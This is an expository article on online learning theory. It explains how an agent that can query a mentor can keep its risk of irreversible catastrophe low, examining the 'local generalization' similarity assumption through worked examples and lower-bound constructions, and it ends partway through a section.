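# Transfer of knowledge between similar inputs in online learning, and how it limits the cost of avoiding catastrophe

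## Online learning when one mistake cannot be undone

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies agents that learn while they act. In the usual statistical approach, an algorithm builds a model from a training set, and the model is then tested on separate data. Online learning interleaves these two phases. Data arrive one item at a time, and the algorithm must commit to an answer on each item before learning anything from it. The theory also drops the assumption that the data come from a fixed random source. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) uses the term to mean minimizing regret under worst-case assumptions, so an adversary may choose the data specifically to make the algorithm fail.

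### The usual setting and its goal

At each time step, the agent receives an input that describes its current situation, such as an email, an X-ray image or the view through a windscreen. It chooses an action, and the action earns a payoff, a number that measures how well things went. Then the agent gets some feedback and revises how it chooses actions. In the version of the problem with the most feedback, the agent learns what payoff every action would have earned. A spam filter, an example from the foreword to Orabona's book, gets less feedback because users correct it only on the emails that reach the inbox.

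Against an adversary an absolute score means little, since the adversary can make every action pay badly. Theorists therefore measure regret, which is how much worse the agent does than some reference policy on the same data. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the simplest version, in which there are no inputs, only $k$ actions, $T$ time steps and payoffs between 0 and some ceiling $h$. The reference is the single action that would have earned the most in hindsight. If $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the agent took, the average regret is

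$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t)\right].$$

The usual goal is for this average to go to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the payoffs are. This is called "sublinear regret" because it means the total regret grows more slowly than $T$.

An agent with a predictable rule cannot reach the goal, because the adversary can give a payoff of 0 to the action the agent is about to take and 1 to all the others. The agent then averages at least half a unit less per step than the best fixed action. The exponential weights algorithm, or Hedge, avoids this by randomizing. It keeps a weight for every action, raises the weight a little whenever that action would have had a high payoff, and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. Hartline shows that its average regret is at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k / T}$.

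With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound on average regret over 10,000 steps is about 0.017, and the bound on total regret is about 167. Over a million steps, the bound on the average falls to about 0.0017, while the bound on the total rises to about 1,665. An agent can therefore meet the standard and still keep making serious errors for ever, as long as they become increasingly rare. The standard is sensible for tasks such as choosing which advertisement to show.

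Much here depends on the ceiling $h$, though. In this model an action affects only the current step's payoff, and the worst possible error lowers that payoff by $h$.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose instead that the first choice determines every later payoff. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes an agent with two possible outputs, 0 and 1. In one environment, output 0 leads to heaven, with a payoff of 1 at every step, and output 1 leads to hell, with a payoff of 0 at every step. In the other environment, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in collects a total payoff of $T$ over $T$ steps. Without that knowledge, the agent has no evidence to guide its first choice, and either output earns it nothing in one of the two environments.

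Randomizing worked in the simple game above, but it helps little here. If an agent flips a coin, its expected reward is $T/2$ in either environment, so its average regret stays at one half however long it runs. The agent learns which environment it is in from its first action, but by then it can no longer use that knowledge.

This problem, which later authors call "Heaven or Hell", is awkward for learning theory because most algorithms with guarantees learn by trying actions. Many of them explore optimistically, treating an unfamiliar action as promising until results show otherwise. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that optimism assumes later gains can offset early mistakes.

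Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a reason to doubt that a cleverer way of exploring would get around the difficulty. They consider agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally, from wherever they find themselves, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying every course of action, because if it gave up on one, it would fail to act optimally in some environment where one more try would bring the highest reward for ever after. If a course of action carries even a small fixed chance of destroying the agent, and the opportunity keeps coming up, repeated tries make destruction certain. The paper's theorem is that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach the situations where it could destroy itself. The proof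 assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward for ever, though Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that existing agents of this kind run into the same trouble without that assumption.

A more lenient standard can define the problem away. Hutter suggests counting the first choice in Heaven or Hell as one wrong decision, instead of counting the full loss of $T$ units of payoff, because nobody should take too much blame for a choice they lacked the information to get right. This seems a fair way to judge the agent's competence, but it does little for anyone harmed by the mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that under standards of this sort an agent that walks into hell counts as a success, since all actions are equally good once it is there.

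Other approaches change the problem, most commonly by assuming that every error is recoverable. Either someone resets the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, so that a catastrophe lasts only one episode, or the environment always offers a way back from any state to any other. Both can be true in a simulator, but in the real world a car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Developers could confine all learning to a laboratory, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations once they are in use, and trained models often behave unpredictably in those.

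In a smaller body of work, the designers give the agent safety rules in advance. They either tell it exactly which actions cause catastrophe or give it one policy that they know to be safe and let it look for improvements from there. The agent then never has to cause a catastrophe to learn what to avoid. This works when somebody can write the rules down, but in an unfamiliar situation the designers may know no more than the agent does.

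That leaves asking somebody who knows.

### A learner that can ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) model this setting in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, a wrecked robotic vehicle or a society-wide disaster. The agent has a mentor, such as a doctor who oversees an AI doctor or a driver who can take the wheel. The mentor has a fixed policy, which assigns an action to every possible input. At each step, the agent sees the input $x_t$ and either picks an action itself or queries the mentor. When it queries, the mentor shows the action they would take for that input and the agent earns that action's payoff, so the step is exactly as safe as if the mentor had acted.

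Payoffs have an unusual meaning in this model. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of taking action $y_t$ in input $x_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

$$\mu_1(x_1,y_1)\cdot \mu_2(x_2,y_2)\cdots \mu_T(x_T,y_T),$$

and the agent's aim is to make this product large. There is no need to assume that the risks at different steps are independent, because each factor is already conditional on survival up to that point.

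A small risk at every step lowers the product of the payoffs far more than it lowers their average. If every action carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, each payoff is 0.999, and so is the average, which is excellent by the usual standard. The product, which is the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe, falls to one half after 693 steps. After 10,000 steps it is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.000045, roughly one in 22,000. To get through 10,000 steps with 99% probability, the agent would need to reduce the risk to about one in a million per step.

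It also isn't enough for the risk per step to shrink as the horizon gets longer. It has to shrink fast enough, as a few cases show:

| Risk at each step | Chance of no catastrophe, $T$ = 10,000 | Chance of no catastrophe, $T$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0045% | practically zero |
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | practically zero | practically zero |
| $1/T$ | 37% | 37% |
| $1/T^{1.5}$ | 99% | 99.9% |

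If the risk of catastrophe at each of $T$ steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step goes to zero as $T$ grows, as sublinear regret requires, but a catastrophe at some point is almost certain. The total risk goes to zero only if the risk per step falls faster than $1/T$.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell accordingly ask for more. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, on the same inputs:

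$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. They then make two demands. The expected value of $R_T$ must go to zero as $T$ grows, even for the least favourable mentor and payoffs. This is subconstant regret, and it concerns the total, with no division by $T$. The expected number of queries must also be sublinear, so that the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero. An agent that sent 100 queries in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million would be on such a path. Either demand is trivial without the other. An agent that always asks has no regret at all, and an agent that never asks has no queries.

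Subconstant regret is possible even though an agent's total risk never falls during a run, because $T$ is the length of the whole run, and the agent can choose its settings to suit that length. An agent that sets out to act for a million steps can use stricter settings from its first step than one that sets out to act for 10,000, and its total risk over the longer run can be lower.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the mentor. If the mentor has a 98% chance of staying safe for the whole period, the agent's chance will be close to 98% for large $T$. If the mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, low long-run regret is of little use. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this, and think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they think it may be better to do without the application.

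The model also differs from ordinary online learning in that the agent never observes a payoff. In real life, people can see whether a catastrophe happened, and occasionally a near miss, but not how probable a catastrophe was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers. This makes its task harder, but it also means that the payoffs don't affect what the agent does. A guarantee for its behaviour therefore holds simultaneously for every payoff function that fits the model's assumptions, and nobody has to know which one is correct.

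### How hard the mentor's policy is to learn

The agent can ask the mentor less and less often only if it can predict what the mentor would do. But in the standard model, no agent can do better than guess if an adversary picks the correct action at every step with a fresh coin flip. Learning theorists therefore assume that the correct actions follow some policy from a known set, called the policy class, and study how rich that set can be before learning fails. The two common measures of richness can differ greatly, even for a very simple class.

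A mentor might brake whenever the distance to an obstacle is below some threshold, and otherwise drive on. Distances are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent knows that the mentor follows this kind of rule but doesn't know the threshold, so the policy class contains one policy for every possible threshold.

The VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. At a single distance, some thresholds lead to braking and others to driving on. With two distances, one combination is missing, because no mentor of this kind brakes at the longer distance and drives on at the shorter. Thresholds therefore have a VC dimension of 1, which is nearly the lowest possible.

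The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force when it picks the inputs one by one. Let it start with a distance of 1/2. Whatever the agent predicts, the adversary declares the opposite to be correct. If the correct answer was "brake", the threshold must lie above 1/2, and the next input is 3/4; if it was "drive on", the next input is 1/4. Each round costs the agent one mistake and halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, and some threshold always remains that agrees with every answer so far. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) contains this construction as a tree of midpoints. An interval on the real line always has a midpoint, so the tree never ends, and the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite. (If the threshold could take only 1,000 different values, the adversary would run out after nine forced mistakes.)

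Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) recall in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* that agents can learn a class online against a full adversary if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. When the dimension is a finite number $d$ and the mentor's policy belongs to the class, some algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes, no matter how long it runs. However, few interesting classes qualify for this guarantee. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, mention both thresholds and neural networks as classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

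The halving game is unrealistic, however, because the adversary has to place every distance precisely inside an interval that soon becomes microscopic, and distances in traffic don't arrive that way. Suppose instead that distances were spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, and that the agent learned the right answer after every step. If it picked any threshold consistent with the answers so far, it would make fewer than 20 mistakes on average in 10,000 steps. It can err only when an input falls in the gap between the nearest "brake" and "drive on" examples, and that gap shrinks quickly.

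Smooth inputs lie between purely random inputs and fully adversarial ones. At each step the adversary chooses a probability distribution, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the input is drawn at random from it. To keep the distribution from being too concentrated, the probability of any region may be at most $1/\sigma$ times the region's share of the whole input space, where $\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\sigma = 1$ the inputs are uniformly random, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the constraint on the adversary disappears. With $\sigma = 0.1$, once the agent has narrowed the threshold down to an interval of length 0.001, the adversary can hit that interval with probability at most 1% at each step. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that regret in this setting is nearly as low as in ordinary learning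 from a fixed random source, so regret again depends on the VC dimension, and thresholds become easy to learn.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell adopt both conditions. They assume that the agent knows a policy class containing the mentor's policy, and that either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. They also assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input must be nearly as safe for a similar one. They prove that an agent can meet both of their demands under these assumptions.

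The halving game suggests why similarity should matter so much. The adversary's inputs cluster around the threshold, and the later mistakes happen at distances almost identical to ones the mentor has already answered for. Counting mistakes gives each one equal weight, but if braking very slightly too late is only very slightly more dangerous than braking on time, most of them do almost no harm. Under this assumption, Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that an agent with a mentor can handle thresholds even when a full adversary picks every input, which no agent can do in the standard model.

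## What the similarity assumption says

Local generalization assumes that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe in a similar input as whatever the mentor would do there, which may itself be dangerous. For example, braking very slightly too late is usually only slightly more dangerous than braking on time, and the assumption rules out cases where it is much more dangerous. It has to hold for every pair of inputs, however rare.

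### The formula

The mentor's policy $\pi^m$ and the payoff functions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$ satisfy local generalization if there is a number $L > 0$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every time step $t$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $x$ is the agent's current input, and $x'$ is another input, perhaps one where the agent asked for help last week. The first payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe now if the agent does what the mentor would do now. The second is the same chance if the agent instead repeats what the mentor did in $x'$. The left-hand side is therefore the added risk from repeating the mentor's action from $x'$. On the right, $\|x - x'\|$ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and the similarity constant $L$ converts that distance into a probability. If $L$ is 0.02 per metre, using advice from an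 input 3 metres away adds at most 6 percentage points to the risk.

Both payoffs are for the same input, $x$. The other input, $x'$, is only where the advice came from, so it doesn't matter how dangerous $x'$ was.

Both payoffs are also from the same time step. The payoff functions can change in any way between steps, as long as the payoff from borrowed advice is never too far below the payoff from the mentor's own choice. But the mentor's policy is fixed, so if the mentor drives differently on icy roads, the input must include whether the road is icy.

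Payoffs are probabilities, so two of them cannot differ by more than 1. The inequality therefore holds automatically for any two inputs at least $1/L$ apart. With $L$ at 0.02 per metre, that distance is 50 metres, and advice from further away may be fatal without violating the assumption. $L$ also depends on the unit of distance, so 0.02 per metre is the same as 0.0002 per centimetre.

Swapping $x$ and $x'$ gives a separate condition, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the mentor brakes on one input and drives on when given the other. An agent that wrongly copies the braking may stop on a clear road, which is usually harmless, but one that wrongly copies the driving may hit something. Local generalization limits how bad either error can be.

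The absolute value makes the condition slightly stronger than safety requires, because it also prevents borrowed advice from being much safer than the mentor's own choice. When the mentor always picks the safest action, borrowed advice can never be safer, so the absolute value makes no difference.

The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but anyone judging how much protection the assumption gives needs at least a rough idea of it, because the bounds on the agent's extra risk grow in proportion to $L$.

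### Where the mentor's action changes

If the mentor would take the same action in both inputs, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds whatever the payoffs are. For example, when a mentor drives at a steady speed from dry road onto ice, the risk may jump from one in a million to one in a hundred within a centimetre. Local generalization still holds, because an agent that copies the mentor's advice from the dry road does what the mentor would do on the ice and runs the same risk as the mentor would.

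Even a mentor who never brakes under any circumstances satisfies the assumption for every positive $L$, however often that mentor crashes.

All the content of the assumption therefore lies in pairs of inputs where the mentor's actions differ. This allows an equivalent version that is often easier to check. Take an input $x$ and an action $b$ that the mentor takes in at least one input, and let $d_b(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest inputs where the mentor takes $b$. Applying the inequality to closer and closer inputs of that kind gives

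$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, b)| \le L\, d_b(x).$$

The two actions must therefore be almost equally safe close to the boundary between "brake" and "drive on". Further from the boundary, the difference can grow by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the mentor never takes some action anywhere, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, the assumption puts no limit on how dangerous that action is, but an agent that only copies the mentor won't try it.

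### Lipschitz payoffs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*, an earlier version of their work, used a more familiar condition. They assumed that the payoff function was Lipschitz continuous in the input, meaning that for every action $y$ and every pair of inputs,

$$|\mu(x, y) - \mu(x', y)| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This assumption is much like local generalization, but here the action stays the same while the input changes. An action should have similar effects in similar situations. The assumption doesn't involve the mentor, and it covers every action, including those the mentor never takes. Researchers often make it for contextual bandits, which are learning problems where the agent sees an input, picks an action and learns only that action's reward.

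In the later version, Plaut, Zhu and Russell replaced Lipschitz continuity with local generalization. They proved that Lipschitz continuity with constant $L$ implies local generalization with constant $2L$ when the mentor is optimal, meaning that the mentor takes the action with the highest payoff for every input.

The proof follows the borrowed action to the input it came from and back again. The agent is in $x$ and uses the advice from $x'$. By Lipschitz continuity, the borrowed action is nearly as safe in $x$ as it was in $x'$:

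$$\mu(x, \pi^m(x')) \ge \mu(x', \pi^m(x')) - L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

In $x'$ the borrowed action is the mentor's own choice. The mentor is optimal, so this choice is at least as safe there as the action the mentor would take in $x$:

$$\mu(x', \pi^m(x')) \ge \mu(x', \pi^m(x)).$$

Lipschitz continuity then applies a second time, to the action $\pi^m(x)$, on the way back from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mu(x', \pi^m(x)) \ge \mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

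Together, the three inequalities show that

$$\mu(x, \pi^m(x')) \ge \mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - 2L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

In $x$, the action borrowed from $x'$ is therefore worse than the mentor's own choice by at most $2L\,\|x - x'\|$. It can't be better, since the mentor's choice is optimal in $x$, so the absolute difference has the same bound, which completes the proof.

The factor of 2 is unavoidable. Suppose inputs lie between −1 and 1, action A has payoff $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{x}{2}$ and action B has payoff $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{x}{2}$. Both payoffs change at a rate of one half, so they are Lipschitz with $L = \tfrac12$. An optimal mentor takes A below zero and B above it. At $x = 0.2$, B's payoff is 0.6 and A's is 0.4, and the nearest inputs where the mentor takes A are just over 0.2 away. Copying the mentor's action from there lowers the payoff by 0.2. That is a loss of just under 1 per unit of distance,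 and 1 is twice the Lipschitz constant. The loss grows this fast because B's payoff rises with $x$ while A's falls, so the gap between them widens at the sum of the two rates.

The proof also needs the mentor to be optimal. Suppose A always has a payoff of 1 and B always has a payoff of 0.5, so the payoffs are as smooth as possible. If the mentor switches from A to B at some point, an agent just on the A side of the switch can still lose 0.5 by copying the mentor's choice of B from a nearby input. No value of $L$ guarantees that this loss is at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs, because that distance can be arbitrarily small.

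### Smooth policies and statistical generalization

Local generalization allows the mentor to switch abruptly between actions as the situation changes gradually, provided that both actions are about equally safe where the switch happens. It therefore doesn't require the mentor to do similar things in similar situations. If only two actions are available, a mentor who uses both has to switch abruptly somewhere along any continuous path from a situation where they take one to a situation where they take the other.

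A gradually changing policy is not enough either. Suppose a mentor must set a valve to exactly the number on a gauge, and any mismatch causes an explosion. The mentor's policy changes gradually, since the setting rises by 0.1 when the reading does. But using the setting for any other reading causes an explosion, however close the two readings are. Again no $L$ works, because even a tiny error in the action makes the payoff much worse.

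The word "generalization" also has an established meaning in machine learning. A model generalizes if, on average, it performs about as well on new data as on training data from the same source. A spam filter that classifies 99.9% of new emails correctly generalizes well by this standard, even if all the emails it misclassifies are from the user's doctor.

Local generalization involves no model, no training data and no average. Whether it holds depends only on the payoffs, the mentor's policy and the distances between inputs, so it is already true or false before the agent has learned anything. (For agents whose actions affect later inputs, there is a version about the probabilities of what comes next.)

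Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe the assumption as the ability to transfer knowledge between similar states. They defend it partly by arguing that this ability seems fundamental to intelligence and that psychologists and education researchers understand it well. This is a reason to expect capable agents to transfer what they learn, but a much weaker reason to expect the transfer to be safe, since people also confidently apply old lessons where they don't work. The inequality is a claim about the task, so evidence for it would have to come from the task.

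### Stopping before a cliff

Lipschitz payoffs and an optimal mentor are sufficient but not necessary for local generalization, which can hold even when an action's payoff drops from 1 to 0 at a single point.

A car is moving towards a cliff, and the input $x$ is its distance from the edge in metres. At each step it can drive forward or stop. Stopping is always safe. Driving forward is safe at a distance of $c = 10$ metres or more, but fatal at any shorter distance. The payoff of driving is 1 at 10 metres and 0 at 9.99 metres. This payoff is not Lipschitz for any $L$, because two inputs on opposite sides of the 10-metre mark can be less than $1/L$ apart and still differ in payoff by 1.

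Now consider a mentor who drives at 12 metres or more and stops at any shorter distance. There are three ranges to check:

- **At 12 metres or more,** the mentor drives. An agent that borrows the advice to stop loses nothing, because stopping is always safe.
- **From 10 metres up to 12,** the mentor stops. An agent that borrows the advice to drive also loses nothing, because driving is still safe there.
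- **Below 10 metres,** the mentor stops, and an agent that borrows the advice to drive goes over the cliff. The cost is 1, the largest possible.

Local generalization requires $L$ times the distance to the source of the advice to be at least that cost of 1. The nearest input where the mentor drives is at 12 metres, more than 2 metres from any input in the fatal range, so the assumption holds with $L = 0.5$ per metre. It fails for any smaller $L$, because the product then falls below 1 for inputs just under 10 metres.

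The same calculation works for any margin. If the mentor starts stopping $s$ metres before the fatal range begins, the smallest $L$ that works is $1/s$:

| Mentor stops below | Margin before the fatal range | Smallest $L$ that works |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 5 m | 0.2 per metre |
| 12 m | 2 m | 0.5 per metre |
| 10.1 m | 0.1 m | 10 per metre |
| 10 m | none | no $L$ works |

The mentor in the last row drives at 10 metres or more and stops at anything less. At 9.99 metres, the nearest distance at which the mentor drives is 1 centimetre away, so $L$ would have to be at least 100. At 9.9999 metres it would have to be at least 10,000, and the required $L$ keeps growing without limit as the distance approaches 10 metres.

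All four mentors have a payoff of 1 at every distance, so each is perfectly safe and optimal, and their accident records are identical. They differ in what happens to somebody who copies them imprecisely. Local generalization is thus partly an assumption about the mentor's safety margin, and an expert who habitually leaves little margin can be a dangerous teacher without ever having an accident. A wide margin has no downside in this model, since only catastrophes count, but in real life a driver who always stops early gets less done.

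A perfectly sharp boundary is also a little unrealistic. Brakes and road surfaces vary, so the chance of going over the edge would probably rise over a stretch of road and not all at once. Suppose driving forward is certain to be safe at 10 metres and certain to be fatal at 7, and that its payoff falls steadily in between. Even the mentor with no margin now satisfies the assumption, with $L = 1/3$ per metre. If the payoff falls over $w$ metres and the mentor has a margin of $s$ metres, the smallest $L$ that works is

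$$\frac{1}{s + w}.$$

If the mentor keeps a 2-metre margin and the payoff falls over 3 metres, the largest loss per metre is 0.2. In this worst case, a car at 7 metres follows the advice to drive that was given at 12 metres, and loses a full unit of payoff over a distance of 5 metres. A gradual rise in danger can therefore substitute for a cautious mentor, and vice versa. The assumption breaks down completely only when the danger starts abruptly and the mentor goes right up to it.

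### Spots on an X-ray

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use a medical example to make the assumption plausible. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1-millimetre spot, if the two are alike in density, location and so on.

Taken literally, this is an argument for Lipschitz payoffs, since it compares the risk for two different inputs. It supports local generalization only when we also consider the doctor's policy. Suppose the risk of leaving a spot alone rises by one percentage point with each extra millimetre, while the risk after a biopsy stays the same. The payoffs are then Lipschitz with $L = 0.01$ per millimetre. If the doctor always chooses the safer option, local generalization holds with $L = 0.02$, by the proof above. An agent that treats a 3.1 mm spot as the doctor treated a 3 mm spot therefore adds at most 0.2 percentage points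 to the risk.

They also consider what happens if the risk rises abruptly for any spot over 3 millimetres. In that case, they write, local generalization may fail if the agent represents a spot simply by its size. The cliff example shows why "may" is the right word. Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when a spot is left alone is 0.999 up to 3 millimetres and 0.95 above that, and the chance after a biopsy is 0.999 for every size. The result depends on the doctor:

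- A doctor who leaves every spot up to 3 millimetres alone and takes a biopsy of anything larger gives advice that doesn't transfer. Just above 3 millimetres, copying the advice for a very slightly smaller spot costs 0.049, and no $L$ can account for this.
- A doctor who takes a biopsy of everything over 2.5 millimetres is easier to learn from. The spots above 3 millimetres are all more than half a millimetre away from any spot this doctor leaves alone, so the assumption holds with $L = 0.098$ per millimetre.

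Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead propose choosing a representation in which spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres lie far apart. This makes the assumption much easier to satisfy, but a person or an algorithm then has to know which small differences matter.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that an action that is safe in one state may not always be safe in a nearby one, depending on what "nearby" means. They would like to find alternatives to the assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest a less strict version for future work. As it stands, one bad pair of inputs makes the assumption false for a given $L$, even if the agent would almost never encounter that pair.

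### A finite set of inputs

Suppose the agent will only ever see spots that are 2, 3 or 3.1 millimetres wide. The risk still jumps at 3 millimetres, and the doctor still takes a biopsy only above that size. No $L$ worked for this doctor when spots could have any size, but the assumption now holds with $L = 0.49$ per millimetre. The only costly error is to leave the 3.1-millimetre spot alone, which costs 0.049, and the nearest spot the doctor leaves alone is 0.1 millimetres away.

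If there are finitely many distinct inputs, let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between any two of them. With $L = 1/\delta$, the right-hand side of the inequality is at least 1 for every pair of different inputs, and the left-hand side is always at most 1. The assumption therefore holds for any payoffs and any mentor, including one who chose an action for each input by flipping a coin. The same argument works for an infinite set if different inputs can't get arbitrarily close to each other. For example, different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so $L = 1$ is enough.

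Every digital system has finitely many possible inputs, so some $L$ always exists, and assuming only that one exists adds nothing. For example, a black-and-white camera might have a million pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Any two different images differ by at least one level in at least one pixel, so they are at least 1/255 apart. Local generalization therefore always holds with $L = 255$.

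This value is too large to be useful for transferring knowledge. Two photographs of the same road, taken a moment apart, might differ by one level in every pixel. A person would see no difference, but the distance between them is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}/255$, or about 3.9. With $L = 255$, the assumption guarantees only that using advice from one photograph in the other adds at most 1,000 to the risk, which can never exceed 1. To guarantee at most one percentage point of added risk, $L$ would have to be about 0.0026, which is 100,000 times smaller.

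An agent that could rely only on $L = 255$ would have no assurance about any image except the exact ones it had already asked about. If the same images kept coming back, it could eventually ask about all of them and then stop asking. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for finite sets of states allow for this over a long enough horizon, but they consider it unrealistic because an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

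## Why similarity alone is not enough, and why the agent needs it

Local generalization limits how much harm the agent can do each time it borrows advice, but not how often it borrows the wrong advice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without any limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy, individually tiny errors can add up to near-certain catastrophe. They also prove that without local generalization, one error can be enough to cause catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy is very simple.

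The conditions are otherwise favourable to the agent. In both proofs the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the payoffs stay the same from step to step, and there are only two actions. The inputs are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, so no adversary chooses difficult ones. The agent may use any strategy, as long as its number of queries is sublinear.

### A mentor who follows no pattern

Divide the line from 0 to 1 into $f$ sections of equal length, and flip a coin for each section to decide which action is right there. The mentor always takes the right action, which has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at both ends of the section, but its payoff falls in a straight line towards the middle, so a graph of it shows a triangular dip. For an input $x$ in a section with midpoint $m$, the wrong action's payoff is

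$$1 - L\left(\frac{1}{2f} - |x - m|\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the distance from $x$ to the nearer end of its section. Any input where the mentor takes the other action is at least that far away, so copying the mentor's action from there loses at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. Local generalization therefore holds. Both actions are perfectly safe at the ends of a section, so the result of one coin flip does not constrain the next.

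From one query, the agent learns what to do throughout a section, but nothing about any other section. In sections where it hasn't asked, it can only guess, and on average it guesses wrong half the time. Its own experience doesn't help, because it never observes payoffs.

Suppose the agent acts for 1,000,000 steps and asks for help 1,000 times, with $L = 1$ and about 31,600 sections. The wrong action adds at most a 1 in 63,000 chance of catastrophe, and half that on average. Most people would call such an error negligible. But 1,000 queries can reach only about 3% of the sections, so the agent takes the wrong action on nearly half a million steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly

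$$\left(1 - \frac{L}{4f}\right)^{T/2} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{TL}{8f}\right) \approx e^{-3.95} \approx 2\%.$$

The mentor's chance over the same million steps is 100%.

This calculation follows the informal estimate that Plaut, Zhu and Russell give before their proof. The proof uses much looser constants, so with these numbers it establishes only that, with probability at least 86%, the agent's chance of survival is at most 79%. The loose constants stop mattering as the horizon grows, but for a million steps the informal estimate is more useful.

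### How many sections it takes

The construction works only if the number of sections suits the number of steps and queries. The same estimate, adjusted for the sections where the agent has asked, gives these results for a million steps, 1,000 queries and $L = 1$:

| Sections | Share the agent can ask about | Largest risk from one error | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 1 in 2,000 | 100% |
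| 2,000 | half | 1 in 4,000 | practically zero |
| 31,600 | 3% | 1 in 63,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 2,000,000 | 88% |

With 1,000 sections, an agent that knows where they begin and end can ask once in each and never make a mistake. With as many sections as time steps, it guesses almost everywhere, but the dips are too shallow to do much damage. Doubling the horizon $T$ doubles the number of mistakes but halves the damage from each, so the exponent stays at about $L/8$. That would be enough to show that the agent's extra risk can't always go to zero, but it falls well short of near-certain catastrophe.

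Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore set $f$ to about $\sqrt{QT}$, where $Q$ is the largest number of queries the agent is expected to make in any environment the assumptions allow. When $Q$ is sublinear, $f$ grows faster than $Q$ but more slowly than $T$, so the share of sections with a query goes to zero while the total loss from guessing grows without limit. This choice is convenient for the proof, but with the numbers above, 2,000 sections would be far worse for the agent.

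The theorem is that worst-case expected regret grows at least in proportion to

$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}}.$$

Regret here can mean either the difference between the logarithms of the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe, which has no upper limit, or the difference between their summed payoffs. Asking the mentor more often lowers the bound, but $T/Q$ still grows without limit as long as the number of queries is sublinear in $T$. The agent's worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore goes to zero, even though the mentor's is exactly 1.

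The agent in the earlier example sends 100 queries in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. If it sends 10,000 in a hundred million, its chance of avoiding catastrophe, by the informal estimate, is about 29% over 10,000 steps, 2% over a million and 0.0004% over a hundred million.

The agent fails because the mentor is too complex. If we pick one input from each section, the coin flips can produce every possible combination of actions on those inputs, so the class of possible mentors has a VC dimension of $f$. In the example, $f$ is about 31,600, and it grows without limit as the horizon grows.

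### One dangerous interval

In the companion result, the mentor takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else. For example, a doctor might give the standard treatment to every patient except those whose blood test falls within a narrow range. The class of such policies has VC dimension 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three inputs must also contain the middle one. The inputs are again uniformly random, which makes them as smooth as possible.

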